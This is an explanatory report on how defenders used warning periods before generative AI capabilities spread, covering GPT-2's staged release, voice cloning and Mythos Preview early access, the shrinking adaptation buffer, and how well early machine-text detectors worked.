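# What defenders did with advance warning of generative AI capabilities

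## What a warning period is and how to tell whether it was used

A warning period is the time between the announcement of an AI capability, in public or in private, and the point at which anyone can use it, attackers included. During that time, people outside the developer can prepare for misuse. Those who can act against misuse are called defenders, a term from computer security. For AI, they include platforms, banks, schools, researchers, software maintainers and regulators. Since 2019, developers have several times announced a capability before releasing it widely, partly to give defenders this time. It is hard to establish how defenders used it, because a bank, for example, may drop a procedure soon after an announcement for unrelated reasons.

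A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large number of examples, such as web pages, photographs or recordings, to produce new items of the same kind. GPT-2, the text generator in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), learned to write by predicting the next word across 8 million web pages. People often cannot tell the output of generative models from human work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its running list *Our latest work* in December 2026 that US adults correctly identified AI-made images from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, which is close to chance.

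### How a developer can warn

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, usually smaller or restricted versions first, with time between the steps to study the effects. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes options between releasing research and withholding it. A developer can fix a date in advance, reassess the risk every couple of months, or wait for an outside event, such as another group reproducing the work. The developer can also choose what to release, from a paper describing the idea to a program that anyone can run. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue for delay because nobody can take access back once a technology has become easy to use (they call this an "access ratchet"), so defences are easier to build before that point.

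A developer can also demonstrate a capability without releasing the model to the public. OpenAI did this on 29 March 2024 with Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker from a single 15-second recording. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes what a few trusted partners had done with it and reports the company's decision not to release it widely for the time being.

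Early access for chosen partners goes further, because it gives some defenders the capability itself before attackers have it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. People outside the partner group learn that the model exists but can't use it.

The last form of warning is a public statement of what others should change. Some of these statements are much easier to use than others. In its Voice Engine announcement, OpenAI called for an end to voice recognition as a way into bank accounts. It also asked for policies to protect people's voices, public education, and faster adoption of ways to trace where recordings come from. A bank can act on the first request, and an outsider can check whether it did. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online. No one can put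 a date on that change, and it may not be desirable. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information.

All these announcements reach attackers too. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, and their example is using a cloned voice for fraud, an idea some criminals might not have had on their own. But the same publicity may push a phone company or a platform to spend money on a defence, so a developer cannot keep quiet and expect others to prepare. It can still speak privately to a few of them. According to OpenAI's later account of its Voice Engine work, the company began showing the technology to senior policymakers around the world in the summer of 2023, well before the public heard of it.

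### The adaptation buffer and why it closes

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the wider gap the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She defines it as the gap between frontier models, the most advanced of their day, and the models that have already spread. During this limited window, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still act on it.

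A buffer can begin some time before most defenders learn of the capability. OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 but announced it in March 2024, so a bank that learned of it from the announcement had already lost more than a year of whatever buffer there was.

The buffer closes because any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation as

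p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training. The function f_h converts money into computing operations at the current price of hardware, and f_a converts operations into performance, p, using the current algorithms. Both functions rise over time. So a given budget buys better performance every year (the "performance effect"), and a given performance needs a smaller budget every year (the "access effect"). The access effect is what ends a buffer. The performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead, which means that they will usually be the ones to find the next dangerous capability, and the ones in a position to warn about it.

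Pilz and colleagues' main example is a program that sorts photographs. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. The two long-run trends they report come close to explaining this fall. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, and better algorithms halved the necessary computation every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these would cut the cost about 160-fold.

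Most attackers will never train a model, so the price of running one matters more to them, and that price has fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Its summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months a newer model matched that score for a small fraction of a cent a question.

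The best measurements of how long a buffer lasts concern open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot monitor or withdraw it after release, and users can often remove its safeguards, so an open-weight release is about as clear a case of wide availability as there is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, another running list, gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Its figure for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These estimates differ on whether the gap is narrowing, but in all of them it is a matter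 of months, which is not long for a hospital or a ministry to change how it works.

Toner argues that a government can watch the most advanced models at any moment by concentrating on a few very large developers, but to keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more people every year. She therefore prefers making good use of the buffer to trying to hold the capability back forever, and she names two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide release through limited measures, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. The other is to forecast specific dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation can start sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

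She does not promise that it will work. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly improve the hacking ability of models that have already spread, leaving defenders with no buffer. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) adds that restricting access to a model buys time but doesn't provide a plan for using it. Restriction also delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims, and puts organisations without access behind those that have it.

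### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and their regulators can intervene in the first two steps. A plan for the remaining steps would contain three kinds of adaptation.

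The paper's running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. In it, a criminal uses a language model to write such messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get into the company's computers.

- To avoid the harmful use, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. Governments can also threaten punishment. A penalty comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because it works by putting people off beforehand.
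- To defend against the messages that arrive anyway, the company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- To remedy the damage once the criminal is inside, the company can have seeded its servers with false documents, so that a foreign buyer cannot trust what it gets.

The third kind is easy to forget, perhaps because planning for it means admitting that the defence may fail. Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account for general readers, suggests insurance or compensation for people who lose money to a scam. Neither requires a program that recognises AI-made text, so a search for responses to a warning would miss most measures of this kind if it were limited to new technology.

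### Four tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build this kind of resilience "uneven and largely untested". For any particular defence, four questions help to settle whether a warning period did any good:

1. Did the work start after the warning and before wide availability?
2. Did the people who did the work say that the warning was their reason?
3. Was the defence in use when misuse came?
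4. Did it work?

Work can count as use of the warning period only if it began after the announcement and before the capability was widely available. Work already under way may have turned out useful, but the announcement did not start it. Often the only surviving date is the publication date, which doesn't show when the work began. A paper that appears six weeks after a warning was probably started before it.

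Defenders may also act at the right time by coincidence, so their stated reason matters. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have had the same knowledge anyway. If a technology has one obvious misuse, warning about it is redundant, and a company like Facebook, with many AI researchers of its own, is likely to notice a threat to its platform without help. A stated reason is some evidence but doesn't prove the warning was the cause, since institutions like to look far-sighted, and people still dispute how much preparation warnings have caused.

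Whether a defence was in use depends heavily on what it has to change. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software, which is easy to change, with social habits, which are much harder. Programmers can often write a software fix within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. But in 2019 criminals obtained money by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the ordinary habit of recognising people by how they sound. To stop them with a program that could detect the fake, someone would have had to run it on live calls, which means surveillance, a lot of computing, and false alarms about genuine conversations.

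Those false alarms are one of two kinds of error made by a detector, a program that judges from the content alone whether AI made it. A false alarm, or false positive, is a human-made item that the detector labels as AI-made. A false negative is an AI-made item that it fails to label. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show how often each error occurs or what share of the flagged items are human-made. Suppose a school runs a detector over 1,000 essays, of which students wrote 900 and a language model wrote 100. With a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the detector wrongly flags 18 student essays and catches 90 of the model's, so one flag in six is wrong. If the model had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 20 student essays, so most of its flags would be wrong.

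The record is full enough to put these questions to four warning periods.

| Capability | Form of warning | Start of warning | Wide availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation (GPT-2) | Staged release | 14 February 2019 | November 2019 |
| Deepfakes before the 2020 US election | Public statements | June 2019 | Face-swapping tools already public; election on 3 November 2020 |
| Voice cloning (Voice Engine) | Private demonstrations, then a preview without release | Summer 2023 in private; 29 March 2024 in public | Other companies' voice cloning already available |
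| Finding software flaws (Claude Mythos Preview) | Early access for chosen partners | 7 April 2026 | Roughly August to November 2026, by estimate |

Only the GPT-2 row has two firm dates. Deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that show real people doing or saying things they did not, were circulating before the warnings listed here, so that row uses the election as its deadline. Its start date is that of OpenAI's testimony to Congress about synthetic media, taken from a timeline OpenAI published in August 2019. Voice cloning was also known before 2024, since in 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone had already described a company that offered it. For Mythos Preview, the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* gives the announcement date, and the end months are that date plus AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI measured the lag on earlier models and cautions that it does not predict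 whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

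## GPT-2 in 2019: nine months of staged release and what outsiders did with them

OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2 in full. It started in February 2019 with a small version, added larger ones in May and August, and finished in November. Outsiders spent most of that time on research. They tested how convincing the model's text was, tried to detect it automatically, and built copies of the model. There seems to be no public record of a platform, company or government body changing its existing systems because of GPT-2.

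### The four releases

The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training and a rough measure of a model's size. Given an opening passage, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, though OpenAI reported that a good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of the samples were reasonable. It also made mistakes, sometimes writing about fires burning under water. Users could steer it more closely by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned a version on Amazon reviews so that it wrote new reviews for a chosen star rating.

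In its February announcement, OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It therefore kept back the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version with 8% of the parameters.

In February, OpenAI had no plan for a staged release. It wrote that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not commit to releasing the model in steps until May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Platforms that read the February announcement could not have known whether they had six months or several years to prepare.

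OpenAI's stated purpose for the delay also changed. In February it wanted to give the AI community more time to discuss such systems. In May it wrote about giving people time to assess the models and their effects on society. In its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it hoped the delay had given others time "to adapt and react".

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
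|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Model agreement for sharing unreleased systems; first edition of the final report |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI's own detector; revised edition of the report |

(OpenAI's early announcements give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

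The samples published in May were probably the most useful thing OpenAI gave defenders. OpenAI released about 250,000 for each combination of model size and setting, including text from the two versions that the public could not yet run. Researchers could study the full model's output six months before they got the model. OpenAI generated some samples by limiting each choice to the few most likely words, and others without that limit. The difference matters because the two kinds of text have different statistical patterns. Researchers could not learn from the samples what GPT-2 would write after someone fine-tuned it for their own purpose.

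At each step OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from a model of that size, how they were using the versions already released, and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model similar to the 355-million-parameter version. In August it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might still change its plan to release the full model, but neither did. By November other developers had released larger models, and whatever protection the delay had offered was largely gone. OpenAI said it was continuing so that the community would have one complete staged release to learn from.

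### What the four partners delivered

OpenAI let four research groups analyse the larger versions before releasing them to the public. It also published its non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models, so that other organisations could copy the arrangement.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-2 because a person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show, which OpenAI said was meant to imitate how disinformation campaigns worked at the time. The result is therefore good evidence about propagandists using GPT-2, but much weaker evidence about a program that posts unattended.

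The Cornell group then asked people to rate the credibility of text from different model sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, since it added little to what anyone could already download. Most of the increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August while saying in the same announcement that research on how convincing such text was had made it more cautious.

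The academic account appeared online in November 2020, a year after the full release. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI), reported three experiments in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. The experiments found that people were largely unable to tell the model's text from human writing, and that readers' party loyalties affected how credible they found a story. Reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy.

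That last result weakens the more dramatic version of the 2019 warning, in which fake articles swing public opinion. But propagandists may not want to change minds. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, the Cornell researchers' summary for general readers, points out that the Russian agency behind much of the misinformation in the 2016 US election was trying to entrench existing attitudes. The summary also reports that readers noticed mistakes of grammar or fact in the model's stories but still concluded the stories were authentic, which counts against OpenAI's hope that the public would become more sceptical.

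The second partner was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generated synthetic propaganda for each. Detectors identified this text poorly, although the researchers thought the results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that an extremist group could do this, but it provided no evidence that one had.

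Middlebury's specialist centre had learned to test GPT-2 and was able to test its successor, GPT-3, in the year it appeared, a real but narrow gain in preparedness. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (September 2020), McGuffie and Newhouse reported that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist texts. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved users send it requests, so the company could refuse or cut off a user. McGuffie and Newhouse considered these precautions strong and worried more about copies from developers who took none.

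Of the other two partners, the University of Oregon was developing tests for bias in GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin was studying how well detectors recognised text from versions of the model fine-tuned on specialised subjects, and whether a detector built for one language model worked on another. The final report gives both universities' plans but no results. OpenAI's November findings on bias came from its own tests for gender, race and religion, which it said were not comprehensive.

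Platforms most needed an answer to the Texas question, because Middlebury had shown that fine-tuning was the obvious route for a propagandist, and OpenAI's research had found that fine-tuning made detection less accurate. Nine months may be too short for this kind of work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to publish generative models, notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The first Cornell results arrived in time to inform OpenAI's decisions, but the article was published long after the model was out.

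### OpenAI's watch for misuse

OpenAI also monitored public online forums, because people use them to organise disinformation and harassment. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of its February announcement, so the warning itself had given some people the idea, as Ovadya and Whittlestone feared such warnings would. Nothing suggests that these people went further than discussion.

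By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, which rely on sending many messages to get a few replies. It had found no working code, instructions or actual cases of this. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Forum monitoring can detect attackers who ask for help or boast. A state intelligence service does neither, and it has the money to train its own model, so it need not download OpenAI's. The final report acknowledges that groups at that level are harder to monitor and that an absence of public discussion does not rule out their using the technology. OpenAI also could not easily have traced suspicious posts back to GPT-2, because the model's text carried no mark of its origin and the detectors of the time were not accurate enough to search a social network for it. The monitoring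 supports the more limited conclusion that unskilled attackers, the group most dependent on a public release, had not adopted the model within nine months.

### Copies, and developers who held back

Other developers reacted more visibly than any platform. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 in May and decided not to release its large model. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built GROVER, a similar model that writes news articles, but withheld the large versions and used them to study detection. OpenAI says that both teams explicitly adopted an approach like its own, so they acted during the warning period and because of it. By withholding their large models, they also lengthened the period slightly for everyone else.

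The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, on the grounds that this was as large as the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. By that reasoning, each stage of OpenAI's release could raise the size that others felt free to publish.

Meanwhile, more people were becoming able to build the full model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

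Two replications of GPT-2 led to opposite decisions about publication. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and planned to publish it. He changed his mind, according to the final report, because he wanted to allow a longer conversation about responsible publication. His copy performed worse than the small version already available, so withholding it gave the public limited protection. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their copy in August.

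OpenAI's August announcement stated that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size, but by the end of the month someone had. The warning period therefore lasted about six months if it ended when anyone could obtain a model of this kind, although OpenAI's own schedule ran for nine. A developer can't control when others release similar models, and sometimes it can't control the release of its own. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a service on its own computers and planned to release the parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

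### Was the warning exaggerated?

Many researchers thought so from the start. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that some academics called the claims of danger overblown or disingenuous. Others suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI had shown the model to selected news outlets while keeping it from most scientists. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported the same accusation and noted that OpenAI had given up its purely non-profit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Both events came after the February announcement. They give reason to think that OpenAI benefited from attention, but they don't show that it invented the danger to get it.

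The magazine *The Gradient* published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model, and a reply by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, titled *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). To counter the critics' claim that GPT-2 was nothing special, Zelikman cited its result on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict a word that depends on a long preceding passage. The test measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among. People score between 1 and 2. The best earlier system had scored 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6.

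Zelikman accepted a different criticism, that the method was close to existing ones and the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power. That meant anyone with enough money could repeat the result, and he expected a copy to appear within a few months. He still thought that withholding the model was right, because it made the field argue about a fairly harmless case before a dangerous one arrived. He would have preferred a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem within a set time, but he did not.

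Zelikman also responded to people who found the model's long texts unimpressive. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, which requires thousands of short, varied comments. The model has little room to contradict itself in a comment of a sentence or two. By this reasoning, GPT-2 was dangerous if it could write a plausible reply to a headline, which it could.

Cohen objected to the delay, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. In later research that partly supports him, OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on text from larger models. But researchers had had such text since May, in the published samples. Most of them could not fine-tune the full model and test a detector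 against the result; only a few partners could. A wider partner programme might have met Cohen's objection without a public release.

Others were milder. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the AI community would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research if it succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. He said there were none, so OpenAI was creating one. In its February announcement, the company had also called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

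Clark's defence does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. It is also hard to refute, because a rehearsal counts as useful whether or not anything happens. The defence would have been little help to an outsider deciding how much to spend on preparation.

The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety. The account described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked that caution to its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had by then left the company, objected that this belief had played no part in the decision. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution.

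The documents from 2019 support each side in part. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden leap, which favours Brundage. But in a reply that August, Clark presented GPT-2 as practice for something much more powerful, which favours the other side. Brundage's description of an incremental release fits what happened from May onwards better than it fits the first announcement.

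Clark has since become more critical of OpenAI's original confidence. In his newsletter *Import AI 375*, he recalled that OpenAI had used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims" about safety and policy (Clark, 2024). *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's main lesson, which is that predicted harms do tend to arrive if the prediction rests on a good understanding of the technology, but forecasters are poor at saying when, on what scale and how badly. Defenders need those details to decide whether to act this year. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

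### Platforms and public bodies

OpenAI's November announcement reports work by academic partners and its own staff, but it mentions no social network or email provider that rebuilt a filter because of GPT-2. OpenAI would have had good reason to cite such a change as a success. Press coverage from the time describes researchers working on detection and developers holding models back. Companies keep some security work secret, so some may have made changes without announcing them.

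Google's reCAPTCHA service, which websites use to keep out automated visitors, was the nearest thing to a deployed defence. It had shifted towards judging users by their identity and behaviour, which Zelikman said should help for a while against machine-written comments because the check doesn't depend on the text. But the change was already under way when he wrote his reply to the open letter, and he did not connect it with GPT-2. Public bodies seem to have done no better, since an outsider was able to submit comments written by GPT-2 to a US consultation on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

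One explanation is that platforms had no attractive options. Zelikman went through the changes a platform might make and found drawbacks in each. It could verify that every account belonged to a real person, but only about 0.1% of Twitter's users had verified accounts, and verifying the rest would end anonymity. Letting verified users stay anonymous to each other would be a compromise, but people could sell their accounts. Users could interact only with people they trusted, but that would defeat the purpose of an open forum. A minimum post length would take advantage of the model's weakness at long texts, but only until a better model came along. No company was likely to accept such drawbacks to stop a misuse that nobody had yet observed.

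Another explanation is that the warning had no obvious recipient. Researchers who find a software flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainers privately and publishing only after an agreed time, commonly 90 days. The maintainers can fix the flaw, and the deadline gives them a reason to hurry. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* explains why this practice transfers badly to generative models. Realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which has no maintainer to notify. A developer could inform people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking the claims takes effort and invites accusations of favouritism. GPT-2 posed the same problem because the weakness it exposed was readers' trust in fluent prose.

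### The attempt to agree on publication norms

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI and other AI developers, held a dinner with OpenAI in the spring of 2019 to discuss how to publish risky research. The two began a joint project on the question in June. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details a publisher must get right.

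The project ended with a white paper in May 2021, eighteen months after the full release of GPT-2. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) reports that the consultations found no consensus. Some researchers did not consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their work. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Those who agreed on the goal often disagreed about how to weigh openness against possible harm.

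The white paper makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power used, and should make it normal to discuss consequences. Heads of research should review possible harms earlier in a project and commend staff who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had already started, requiring a statement of broader impact in 2020 and introducing a checklist for authors in 2021. The white paper cites both the NeurIPS statement and GPT-2's staged release as recent pilots, but does not claim that one led to the other.

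All six of the white paper's recommendations concern the people who produce, manage or review research. None covers what a platform, a bank or a public body should do between an announcement and a release. The problems the paper leaves for later include developing common protocols for deploying AI products and giving researchers a way to reach experts who can judge the risks of their work.

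## Text detectors built during the GPT-2 staged release

Much of the defensive work outsiders did during GPT-2's release went into detectors. Between February and November 2019, teams at OpenAI, at Harvard and IBM, and at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute produced five main designs. The simplest counts words, and the most elaborate are language models retrained to tell machine text from human writing. The best was about 95% accurate on GPT-2's output, which is far too low for searching a social network where people write almost everything.

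### How the generator's settings affect a detector

GPT-2 writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the program running the model draws one at random. The user can choose how the draw works:

- Unrestricted sampling draws from the whole vocabulary. Each unlikely word has a tiny chance, but there are so many of them that one turns up now and then, and the text may stop making sense.
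- Temperature is a number that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them alone, and a lower one favours the likely words.
- Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely words. The 2019 tests usually set k to 40.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, allows the most likely words until their probabilities add up to p, for example 0.96. The number of allowed words therefore changes from step to step.

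*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) compared unrestricted, top-k and nucleus sampling on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for a program. Students who had first worked through ten examples together were right 64% of the time on top-k text and over 70% on the other two kinds. A detector was right 88% of the time on top-k text and about 80% on the others. Top-k sampling mostly prevents the strange words and contradictions that people notice, but it also leaves out rare words, and a program can detect their absence.

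This makes a detector's accuracy depend on a setting that only the attacker knows. Ippolito and colleagues trained detectors on each kind of text and tested them on the others, using passages of 192 tokens. Humans wrote half of the passages, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector trained on | Accuracy on top-k text | On nucleus text | On unrestricted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90% | 57% | 44% |
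| Nucleus | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Unrestricted | 48% | 64% | 82% |
| A mixture of all three | 89% | 74% | 72% |

The detector trained on top-k text had probably learned to treat a lack of rare words as a sign of machine writing. Unrestricted sampling produces many rare words, so the detector classified that text as human and did worse than chance. Nucleus text lies between the two extremes, and training on it generalized best to text sampled in other ways.

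### Counting words and measuring likelihood

OpenAI published two simple detectors with its samples of GPT-2 text in May 2019 and invited others to improve on them. Clark, Radford and Wu, all then at OpenAI, described the results in a short note.

The first detector counts how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words appears in a text. It gives more weight to terms that few documents contain, a scheme known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A logistic regression then learns from labelled examples how strongly each term points to a machine, adds up the evidence and converts the total into a probability:

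P(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is the weighted count of one term, each w is that term's learned importance, and b is a constant. The program does not use grammar or meaning, and it uses word order only within pairs of words.

The detector was right 88% of the time on unrestricted text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest. It was right 97% and 93% of the time on top-k text, partly because such text has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. Accuracy was about 15% lower on passages of 500 characters, which is roughly a long paragraph and longer than many social media posts.

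The second detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of n words, the average log-probability is

L = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have an average of −1.5 in natural logarithms. If the third word is a surprise with a probability of 0.001, the average drops to −3.1. The detector compares this number with a threshold and labels the text accordingly. (OpenAI used the total instead of the average, but dividing by n lets one threshold serve texts of different lengths.)

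This method needs far less preparation than the first, since someone only has to set the threshold. When OpenAI used the full GPT-2 to judge top-k text, it reported an accuracy of 82% in its earlier note and 83–85% in its final report. Both figures are lower than the accuracy of the program that counts words.

Text generated with top-k sampling is more predictable than human writing, while text generated with unrestricted sampling is less predictable. A detector that flags predictable text as artificial will therefore pass unrestricted samples as human, so whoever runs it has to know the attacker's settings or use something better than a single cut-off.

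Clark and colleagues then fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and ran both detectors on its fake reviews, without retraining either. On top-k text, the likelihood threshold's score fell from 82% to 76%, and the word counter's fell from 93% to 70%, although about half of the word counter's drop came from the reviews being shorter. The word counter had scored better on ordinary GPT-2 text, but it did worse once the attacker had made a modest effort. OpenAI included samples of these fake reviews in its public dataset, so outsiders could practise on one case of fine-tuning before they could get the full model.

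### GLTR

Detectors can also help readers judge for themselves whether a machine wrote a text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR*, a web page that colours each word of a text by how highly a language model ranks it among its predictions. The public version used the small GPT-2 that OpenAI had released in February, or BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Words in the model's top 10 predictions appear in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red, and all others in purple. Machine text is mostly green and yellow. In the texts that Gehrmann and colleagues examined, people used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did.

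GLTR also shows each word's probability and the model's uncertainty before that word, measured as entropy. Entropy is low where one continuation is much more likely than the others. People sometimes choose an unlikely word even there, which generators rarely do.

To test the tool, the team asked 35 students to pick out the real texts, first among five texts without colours and then among five with them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The gain is encouraging, but the experiment was small and probably overstated the tool's benefit a little. The students were taking a university course in language processing, and they always saw the coloured texts second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Three of every five texts were machine-generated, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%.

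The team also used a program to classify texts by the colours alone. It reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that, given one machine text and one human text, it would rank them correctly 87% of the time. Ippolito and colleagues repeated this on their own data and got between 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. They attributed the difference to the human texts. GLTR's were newspaper articles, scientific abstracts and children's books, whereas theirs were web pages like those GPT-2 had learned from. A detector tested on GLTR's set could get some of its score by recognising kinds of writing. Ippolito and colleagues also doubted that the colours would still help once generators wrote well without leaving such statistical traces.

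### GROVER and RoBERTa

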